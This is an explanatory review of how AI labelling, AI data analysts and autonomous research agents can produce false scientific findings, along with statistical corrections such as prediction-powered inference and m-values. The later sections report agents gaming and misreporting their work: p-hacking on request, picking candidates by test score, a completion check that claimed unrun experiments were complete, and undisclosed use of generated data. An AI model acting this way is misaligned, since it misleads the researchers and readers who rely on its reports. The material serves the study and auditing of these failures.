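Zeng and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, to screen the literature for their 210 papers. It flagged 1,197 of the 1,875 papers as reporting a test or confidence interval for the comparison of models. Two people then read each flagged paper and accepted only 867. Without that check, the estimated share of papers reporting a test or interval would have been 64% instead of 46%.

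*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label texts for social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but more than half of those 85 did not address validating the labels.

Baumann and colleagues then measured how often machine-made labels change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, such as deciding whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

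GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels produced one in 26% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, its labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, its labels led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time. For the smallest models the rate was 50%, only slightly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

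For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports only one could therefore support many false claims.

Highly accurate labels can still lead to a wrong conclusion, because the result also depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the Labour and Conservative manifestos each have 1,000 sentences, of which 300 are right-wing. A model misses 100 of the right-wing Conservative sentences and labels everything else correctly. It is right about 1,900 of 2,000 sentences, or 95%, yet it finds 30% right-wing sentences for Labour and 20% for the Conservatives. This difference would be highly significant on a standard test, although the true difference is zero. In an essay-classification task from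 Baumann and colleagues, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The exact error rates depend on how the study defined an error. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth and counted any change across the 5% significance threshold as an error, so a tiny shift in a borderline result could count. Errors were most common near the threshold but also occurred far from it, and the rates changed little when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Those mistakes may still be more common for one group than another, and a researcher can't tell without some trustworthy labels.

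### Prediction-powered inference

A small sample of expert labels can correct the machine's estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

estimate = mean prediction on the unlabelled data + mean of (expert label − prediction) on the labelled sample

Suppose a language model reads 10,000 newspaper articles and labels 30% as critical of the government. The researcher draws another 500 articles at random, and both the model and a team of experts label them. The model labels 40 articles as critical that the experts consider uncritical, and misses 10 that they consider critical. In this sample, it overestimates the share of critical articles by (40 − 10)/500, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24%.

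The estimate is uncertain because both sets of articles are samples. Its variance is

variance = (variance of the errors)/n + (variance of the predictions)/N

where *n* is the number of articles with expert labels and *N* is the number without. In the example, the errors have a variance of 50/500 − 0.06², or 0.0964, and the predictions have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The total is 0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000, or about 0.000214. Its square root, the standard error, is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 27%.

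The 500 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 24% plus or minus 3.7 points, compared with a margin of 2.9 points when they are combined with the machine labels. Without the model, it would take about 850 expert labels to get the narrower interval. The machine labels alone would give a wrong estimate of 30%, with a margin of only 0.9 points.

Zeng and colleagues' screening provides a rough check on the method, because people later read all the flagged papers. In a random audit of 50 papers, the language model had wrongly flagged ten and missed one, so it overstated the share by 18 percentage points. If those 50 were typical of the 1,875, the corrected share falls from 64% to 46%, the same as the share after the full reading. The close match is partly luck, since the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 58%. The model was so inaccurate that using its labels made the interval only slightly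 narrower than the 50 human labels alone would have.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets for which they had all the true labels. They hid most of the labels and counted how many true labels each method needed to detect a known effect.

| Question | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do chemical modifications of proteins favour regions without a fixed structure? | 316 | 799 | 60% |
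| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Is the median activity of a yeast gene above a set level? | 764 | 900 | 15% |

In each of these applications, the interval from predictions alone missed the true value. For the proteins, even predictions from AlphaFold, a highly accurate model of protein structure, greatly overstated the association.

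If the predictions are poor, their errors can vary more than the labels do, and the original method then gives a wider interval than the expert labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight, λ, which the software sets based on how good the predictions are. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and λ = 0 gives the plain average of the expert labels.

### What the labelled sample has to satisfy

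The method requires no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is, but it relies on the expert labels. Its basic form requires the labelled and unlabelled records to be random samples from the same population. Suppose the model's mean error is −22 points on the hardest fifth of the articles and −2 points on the rest, so the overall mean is −6 points. If the experts label only hard articles, perhaps because these seem most worth their time, the corrected estimate is 30% − 22%, or 8%, although the true figure is 24%. A convenience sample, such as articles already labelled for an earlier project, can cause the same problem.

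The model must also not have learned from the labelled sample. If it has, its errors there will be smaller than elsewhere, and the correction will be too weak. The same problem arises when a researcher uses those 500 labels both to choose the best prompt and to correct the model's output. The expert labels could also have been in a language model's training data if someone had published them online. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) discusses this kind of leakage for studies that use text to forecast outcomes, and recommends preventing it through the choice of model and research design.

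*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way for researchers to use their labels both to train a model and to correct it. As in cross-validation, the method trains on some folds and measures the errors on the others. This wastes less data than using half the labels for each purpose, and in the paper's simulations it gave narrower and more stable intervals.

No version of the method can fix inaccurate expert labels. If the labels miss many cases, as in the earlier example of depression records, the method will adjust the model's estimate towards the wrong rate.

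### Design-based supervised learning

Sometimes there are good reasons to have experts label more of the hard cases. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presents for social scientists, allows this as long as the researcher knows each document's chance of selection and no document has a zero chance. Each document receives a corrected label:

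- Without an expert label, it keeps the machine's label.
- With an expert label, it gets the machine's label plus (expert label − machine label)/π, where π is its chance of selection.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 articles are hard. The researcher randomly picks 400 of the hard articles (π = 0.2) and 400 of the 8,000 easy ones (π = 0.05). Each error on a hard article then counts five times, and each error on an easy article counts 20 times. The total correction is 400 × (−0.22) × 5 + 400 × (−0.02) × 20 = −600, or −6 points over 10,000 articles. Without the weights, the mean error would be −12 points and the estimate would be 18%.

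When every document has the same chance of selection, the two methods give nearly the same estimate of an average. Design-based supervised learning produces a corrected label for each document, which the researcher can use in a regression, for example to test whether newspaper ownership predicts criticism of the government. Prediction-powered inference directly corrects the final estimate, which can be an average, a median or a regression coefficient. Corrected labels have no meaning for single documents. For example, an error of −1 with π = 0.05 gives a label of −19. A few such values can also make the result unstable, which is a reason to avoid very small chances of selection.

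### How well the corrections work in practice

Baumann and colleagues tried several ways of using expert labels in their 37 tasks. When they replaced some machine labels with expert ones without any other correction, false positive rates stayed between 30% and 38%. Using 100 expert labels and no machine labels lowered the rate to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also lowered it substantially. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that has experts label more of the documents the model is likely to have mislabelled, reached the intended 5% with 100 expert labels.

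The corrected methods missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, with miss rates up to 60 percentage points higher. This comparison makes the mixture look better than it is, because a method that reports differences too readily also misses fewer real ones. With 1,000 expert labels, ignoring the machine labels gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

Different settings may explain why that last result seems to contradict the savings that Angelopoulos and colleagues measured. Predictions help most when they are accurate and the unlabelled records greatly outnumber the labelled ones. In some of Baumann and colleagues' smaller datasets, 1,000 labels covered more than half of the documents, so the machine labels could add little. A researcher with millions of documents and a good model is in a situation closer to that of the galaxy study.

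Either way, the number of expert labels largely determines what a study can detect, so researchers should calculate how many they need in advance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this and warns that treating predictions as expert labels leads researchers to plan samples that are too small. In the newspaper example, an interval of plus or minus 2 points would require about 1,160 expert labels if researchers also used the model's predictions, and about 1,750 if they did not. A researcher who counted the 10,000 machine labels as expert labels would conclude that no real expert labels were needed.

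## Choosing one result from many possible analyses

Accurate labels and a valid test still leave a researcher with many decisions. A researcher testing whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players has to decide which players to include, how to measure skin tone, what else to adjust for and which kind of model to fit. In a 2018 project, 29 teams answered this question with the same data. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93).

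Analytic flexibility means that the data and the question allow many defensible analyses, which can lead to different conclusions. It does little harm if readers can see all the results, but it can mislead them when a researcher tries several analyses and reports one because of what it found. Statisticians call this p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result. It can also happen innocently, for example when a researcher looks for mistakes only in results that seem wrong. AI analysts add to the problem because each extra analysis takes so little effort.

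### How false positives accumulate

If there is no real effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. For *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

For 20 tests, this comes to 64%. But analyses of a single dataset are not independent, because they share most of their records and may differ in only one choice. An analysis that adjusts for age will usually give a similar result to one that adjusts for age and income. The table shows how much this correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive, assuming that the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair is equally correlated.

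| Number of tests | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 16% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% | 22% |

Running 100 analyses more than quadruples the false positive rate, even when the analyses are nearly identical. A researcher who wants a particular result also tends to try more varied analyses, which are less correlated.

The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Moritz Hardt, a researcher at Google, pointed out in 2015 that such corrections assume the list of tests was fixed before anyone looked at the data. In practice, each result influences what the researcher tries next. The correction would therefore have to cover every test the researcher might have run if earlier results had been different, and nobody can list all of those tests.

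### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from thousands of Americans. Anyone can download the data and use free software to load them into an analysis program. The 2021–2023 survey has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. If none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would still show a statistically significant association at the 5% level.

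Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 NHANES papers from the past decade that linked a single factor to a single health condition (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*). An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Twenty-eight of these papers reported a link with depression. None corrected for multiple tests, and when Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests together, only 13 links remained significant. Even this correction does not account for any tests that researchers ran but did not publish. Some papers also left out data without explanation. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 10 used only some of the available years. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020,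 although the survey had the relevant data for 1999–2020.

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other. The count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. One pairing appeared six times in a year. Repeated papers can make a chance finding look replicated, even though they all draw on the same survey. For instance, three papers reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more thorough analysis found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food, but the three simpler papers have 15 times as many citations.

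Neither study shows that AI wrote these papers, and the other evidence is indirect. The rise coincides with the spread of chatbots, and Maupin and colleagues showed that chatbots could rewrite published articles well enough to stay below a plagiarism checker's usual warning levels. These papers do show how many findings researchers can extract from one dataset once each analysis takes little effort.

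Suchak and colleagues recommend that data providers require an application before granting access, as UK Biobank does. That may not be enough, since *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* mentions warnings about a similar spread of low-quality genetic studies based on UK Biobank.

### AI analysts told to find support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran an experiment that would be impractical with people. They gave AI analysts the red-card data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, or surveys of American voters. Each dataset came with one hypothesis and a fixed estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. They used four language models and five personas, which are prompts that give the analyst an attitude. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one expected it to be true. The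 fourth was an instruction to search for the strongest defensible support, and the most extreme was an instruction to maximise the evidence by whatever means and conceal the purpose of the exercise.

Another AI system audited 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the doubting persona and the most extreme one in the voter surveys, and by 66 points in the programming trial. The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them. It rejected 57% of runs by the most extreme persona and 23% of those by the neutral one. Unlike readers of a published paper, the auditor could read the full record of each run, including the discarded analyses.

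The two personas that just doubted the hypothesis or expected it to hold differed modestly. The large gaps therefore provide evidence about the effect of a user asking for support, but little about the effect of a user's opinions.

### AI analysts given only a belief

A second experiment directly tested the effect of opinions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. For each question, they wrote two opposing personas and gave each one to 20 AI analysts. Each persona was a short statement of belief followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No prompt told the analyst to cheat or aim for a particular answer. Each analyst ran ten rounds of ten analyses, could see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 analyses to report.

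On immigration, the two groups of AI analysts reached opposite conclusions on average. Their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap between human teams with opposing views on immigration had been 2.8 points, so the AI gap was 72% as large. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. The two groups' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, which could only have come from the analysts' choices.

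The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the analysts decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a result to report. In one case, two analysts got almost the same negative estimate from a simple model but responded differently, and either response could appear in a respectable paper. The anti-immigration analyst took the estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration analyst suspected confounding by differences between countries and added another adjustment.

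Across the four questions, 137 of the 160 reports (86%) passed an AI review for major errors. People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of them, and a majority of reviewers passed 31. But these reviewers often disagreed with one another and saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, with nothing about the other 99. Each run of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

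The experiment's design made it unusually easy for beliefs to affect the results. The analysts were prompted to recall their perspective at the start of every round and had to produce 100 varied analyses before choosing one. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked the same question about immigration but stated an anti-immigration belief only once. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. The average estimates hardly changed, and the conclusions changed by no more than chance could explain. Averaging all the statistical models in a run could hide some selection, but the stable conclusions suggest that the belief had little effect. Whether an opinion biases an AI analyst probably depends on how extensively the task requires it to search through possible analyses.

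Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents for the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while its estimates stayed much the same. In at least 10 of those 18 runs, the plan did not specify what would count as support. The number of supporting runs for Codex rose only from 3 to 5.

An AI analyst can produce false positives even when the user has no belief or hypothesis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four recent agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a valid test. Claude Opus 5.5 performed best. Many users could write a similar prompt without intending to p-hack.

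### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to measure how unusual a reported result is among those from other plausible analyses. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers what other data might have shown. The m-value keeps the data fixed and considers what other analyses might have shown:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀)

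Here t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the plausible ones. Both can be effect estimates or Z-statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error). A result in the middle of the distribution of T has an m-value near 1, and one in the most extreme 5% has an m-value below 0.05.

Agentic Bootstrap uses AI analysts to estimate this distribution. For the immigration question, it worked as follows:

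1. A language model wrote one persona for each side of the debate and a neutral one.
2. Twenty AI analysts with each persona ran 100 analyses apiece, and the software recorded all of them, about 6,000 in total.
3. AI reviewers checked and revised the analyses and rejected those with major errors, leaving 4,392.
4. The researchers sorted the 4,392 results by size to form a reference distribution.
5. They located each published result in this distribution and doubled the share of analyses that were at least as extreme in the same direction.

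One human team reported a Z of −12.2. Its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as negative. The reference distribution cost about $100, and researchers can reuse it for any other result on the same question. Analyses from the same run resemble one another, so Miao and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, much as a grouped split keeps a patient's records together.

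The middle 95% of the AI analysts' effect estimates spanned 2.8 times the width of the average confidence interval from a single analysis. For this question, the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of survey respondents did. Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been random draws from the reference distribution. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting.

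### Which analyses count as plausible

An m-value depends on which analyses the reviewers accept. Suppose 100 of the 4,392 analyses are at least as extreme as a reported result, giving it an m-value of 0.046. If a stricter reviewer removes another 1,000 analyses but none of those 100, the m-value rises to 0.059 and the result no longer looks unusual. The human reviewers' disagreements suggest that changes of this size are realistic.

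The prompt also affects the distribution. It listed seven kinds of choice for the AI analysts to vary, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. Balaji and colleagues warn that a fixed list can miss choices that matter. When Bertran and colleagues sorted their analysts' decisions into preset categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. Miao and colleagues also had to choose the mix of personas. They gave each side and the neutral persona the same number of runs, but real researchers may not divide so evenly.

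AI analysts also appear to choose analyses differently from people. Alizadeh and colleagues described each model by 174 choices and compared about 857,000 pairs of models from different groups (human teams, Claude Code and Codex). No pair matched exactly, although 32% of the human models exactly matched another human model. Half of the Claude Code runs used the 13 countries from the original study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. In Miao and colleagues' data, about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the AI analysts never tried. Some human results may therefore look extreme because people use different methods, rather than because they searched for a striking result.

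Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex, and the human results ranked in nearly the same order as before (a correlation of 0.93). The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on one company's software. The sample may still be biased, however, because different AI agents may make similar analytic choices. In Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, the two agents' models resembled each other more than either resembled the human ones.

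Even a fair sample would not show which result is correct. If most analysts overlook the same confounder, the one analysis that adjusts for it may get a small m-value. A small m-value is therefore a good reason to ask researchers to justify their analysis, but not enough to reject it. A researcher could also select a extreme result without getting a small m-value. For the immigration question, the middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so someone could search for a highly significant Z of −5 and still have an m-value above 0.05.

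### Committing to an analysis in advance

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis, exclusions and analysis plan before they see the data. This works best when the data do not yet exist, because with a public dataset such as NHANES, a researcher can look first and register afterwards. Hardt considers preregistration too restrictive for most complex analyses, in which early results legitimately influence later steps.

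A plan should also state what result would count as support. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code for favourable results, its estimates hardly changed, but the number of supportive conclusions rose from 2 to 18. A plan that fixed only the statistical model might not have prevented that change.

Preregistration faces a further problem when a language model labels the data, because a researcher can test any number of prompts on an existing model before registering one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that does not exist yet:

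1. Develop the prompts and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible release.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with no real effect. In one, the model classified peer reviews as AI-written or not, though all were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it picked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. A "hack" was any combination that labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. With the next model, 17 of 23 hacks in the first task (74%) and 32 of 44 in the second (73%) did not reproduce. In the team's own preregistered test, 6 of 7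 hacks failed. The average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks.

These rates look less impressive when compared with a chance baseline. In the food-diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results counted as hacks, so if successive models' results were unrelated, about 76% of hacks would disappear on the next model, slightly more than actually did. With 100 diaries, a score of 53% is well within chance variation, so most of these hacks were probably luck and disappeared when the next model produced a new result. For the peer reviews, the baseline is 88%, so hacks persisted more often than chance would predict. If a prompt has a strong bias that the next model shares, it would pass this safeguard.

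The protocol also leaves the texts unchanged, so if a researcher picks a subgroup of diaries in which the second day has fewer calories by chance, an accurate new model will find the same difference.

### Reporting the whole range of analyses

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many plausible analyses and report all of the results, often in a chart that orders the estimates from lowest to highest. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish a multiverse analysis and the exact prompts alongside any AI-generated analysis. If researchers disclosed every prompt, readers would see any instruction to find support for a hypothesis.

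Multiverse reporting suits public data better than preregistration does, because researchers can use it even after seeing the results. But they can still fill the chart with similar, favourable analyses, which is why Thomas and colleagues consider the method inadequate against p-hacking. Including every analysis is also a mistake, because poor ones can widen the range of results until the chart supports no conclusion. Balaji and colleagues mention critics who call this a "black hole".

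Balaji and colleagues' software, ForkSCOPE, is meant to make the selection easier to check. It uses a language model to extract each choice from the analysts' code and reports, with links to the relevant lines, and a person settles the unclear cases. The review screen does not show how any choice would change the result. This is sensible, because a reviewer who can see a choice's effect may judge its plausibility by whether they like the result.

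### Locked data and repeated use

A researcher can also explore one part of the data freely and lock the rest away for a single test of the final hypothesis. This protects against any amount of searching in the first part, but it reduces statistical power. An effect that a study of 1,000 people would detect 80% of the time would reach significance only about half the time in a locked set of 500. Someone other than the analyst should hold the locked data, and an AI analyst should have no access to the folder that contains them.

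Once data are public, nobody can stop researchers from looking at them before choosing an analysis. But NHANES recruits new participants for every survey, so a researcher could explore the older surveys and register a test on the next one before its data are released.

Locked data offers less protection each time the analyst checks results against it and changes something in response, as with any test set. Hardt describes this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit models repeatedly and their scores on the held-out data keep rising after true performance has stopped improving. A research agent that keeps whichever version scores best on the test data overfits to that data in the same way, but much faster.

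Hardt and colleagues designed a reusable holdout to slow this down. The analyst never sees the held-out records and can only send questions to an algorithm that limits how much any single record can affect an answer. The method relies on differential privacy, a technique that protects personal data, typically by adding a little random noise to each answer. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows roughly with the square of the number of records, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many. The remaining limit matters most in small studies and when an AI analyst can send thousands of questions in a day.

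### Replaying the AI analyst

AI analysts allow one safeguard that people do not, because researchers can erase an agent's memory and make it start again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. They take many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then restart the agent on some of the subsamples and record whether it chooses the same analysis again. If *p* is the reported p-value, the corrected one is

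corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where *a* is how often the agent repeats its choice on subsamples where the analysis gives a p-value of *p* or lower, and *b* is how often it does so on the others. Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and repeats its choice on 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or 0.085, which is no longer significant. If *a* and *b* are equal, the p-value does not change.

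In simulations, the correction brought false positive rates close to 5%. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, despite steps it took to limit its search. Some agents also corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

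Unlike the m-value, this method does not require anyone to list the plausible analyses, but it does require many restarts. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The records, or groups of related records, must be independent, which rules out many studies of neighbouring places or successive days. The agent must also report accurately what it did and whether two analyses are the same. The method assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and never revised it. If a researcher reads the first result and asks the agent to try something else, restarting the agent cannot show what the researcher would have asked for after a different result.

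## Agents that carry out and write up whole studies

A research agent, unlike an AI analyst, may start with only a direction, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and produce a finished paper. Readers of the paper do not see the attempts the agent discarded, just as readers of one persona-driven analysis do not see the other 99.

### Where errors enter

| Stage | What the agent does | How a false result can enter |
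|---|---|---|
| Planning | Turns the direction into experiments | It chooses an easy dataset or drops a demanding comparison |
| Coding | Writes the method and prepares the data | The code does something simpler than the plan describes |
| Running | Launches experiments and restarts failed ones | It records a server fault as a scientific result |
| Selecting | Compares its attempts and continues with one | It picks the attempt with the best test score |
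| Writing | Turns output files into text and tables | It copies a number from the wrong run |
| Checking | Reviews its own paper | Its checklist has the same gaps as its code |

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper using agents built on 2025 models. Three failed during coding or evaluation. The agents drifted from the planned method when it proved difficult and declared success despite obvious failures.

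Newer agents usually finish the paper, but they can still miss their own mistakes. In one example from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent based its completion check on the launch script instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. Lee, Kim and colleagues read the working records behind 64 papers. For 58 of the papers, the agent had accepted limited or contradictory evidence that its work was satisfactory. For 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it.

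### Four failures in an artificial task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it in training. Each record is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might accept a row only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The agents had to develop a method for predicting the labels and write a paper about it.

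Because Luo and colleagues controlled the data, they could set a separate trap for each of four failures.

| Failure | Trap | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets under random names, with the best known score on each, and ask for four | Agent Laboratory took the first four listed in 82% of its selections. The easiest datasets made up 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices, but 18% when it could not see the scores |
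| Peeking at test data | Flip 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an honest method cannot reliably exceed 80% or 70% | Neither agent peeked in 20 runs |
| Reporting the more flattering measure | Define two equally good measures and corrupt the test data so that one looks worse | Neither agent consistently favoured the better-looking one, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which came first in the prompt |
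| Selecting by test score | Reverse the test scores of five candidate studies | Both agents often switched to candidates with better test scores |

For the last trap, Luo and colleagues took five candidate studies from each of 20 projects. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst score, and left the training and validation scores unchanged. An agent that ignored the test data would choose as before. The AI Scientist v2 picked the originally top-ranked candidate in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. In 49% of trials after the reversal, it picked the originally bottom-ranked candidate, which now had the best test score. Agent Laboratory picked the originally top-ranked candidate in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it.

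Choosing the candidate with the best test score tends to overstate its accuracy, just as it does when choosing among model settings, and the effect is larger when the test set is small. If five candidates all had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best would score about 80.5% on the 10,000 test records in this experiment, but about 85% on 100 records.

The negative result on peeking does not rule out occasional peeking, because an agent that peeked in one run out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so. The trap also exposed a different problem when The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs where the ceiling was 70% or 80%. Luo and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used only part of the dataset or generated a new one, and did not disclose this in some papers. A perfect score on data that the agent generated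 is not evidence of how its method performs on the benchmark.

### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four failures. For each failure, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80%, since code can show which records a project used for training.

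Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a particular failure, more than three-quarters of the auditor's flags would be false alarms.

Real failures may also be harder to find than those in the test. When the agents produced too few examples of a failure, Luo and colleagues inserted it by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. An agent that makes the same mistake on its own may leave no trace of it in the logs. A newer auditor would probably do better with the same files, but it could not recover unrecorded decisions.

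Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code for any study by a research agent. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that keeps such a record as it works.

| Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Plans, saved before the experiments that use them | Whether the agent changed its question after seeing the results |
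| A timeline with every human instruction | How much of the study people directed |
| Each claim with its evidence, marked if exploratory | Whether the paper presents a chance discovery as a planned test |
| A digital fingerprint of every file | Whether anyone altered a file after the run |
| One command that regenerates the reported numbers without AI | Whether the numbers in the paper follow from the saved results |

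The agent can only add to these records, so it cannot later remove an awkward result. The entries may still be wrong, because a fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since it was recorded.

### 135 papers on 15 open problems

Lee and colleagues tested much newer agents on real research. They asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose a follow-up to one of their own papers and list the conditions it would have to meet. The 15 problems came from fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. It could use the internet, had no time limit, and could return to unfinished work up to five times.

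Nine agents wrote 135 papers. GPT-6-Astra graded each paper four times on integrity, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard. No paper met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Papers passing on integrity, of 15 | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
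| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

These pass rates partly reflect a strict rule. A paper faced about 18 integrity conditions on average and failed if it broke even one. If an agent met each condition 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 15% of its papers would pass. But strictness does not explain the gap between agents. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the integrity conditions, 31 of the 45 papers from the top three agents passed, but still none from the other six.

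The test included no Gemini model and came before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These models could perform quite differently, since Claude Opus 5 met 60% of the integrity conditions and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90%.

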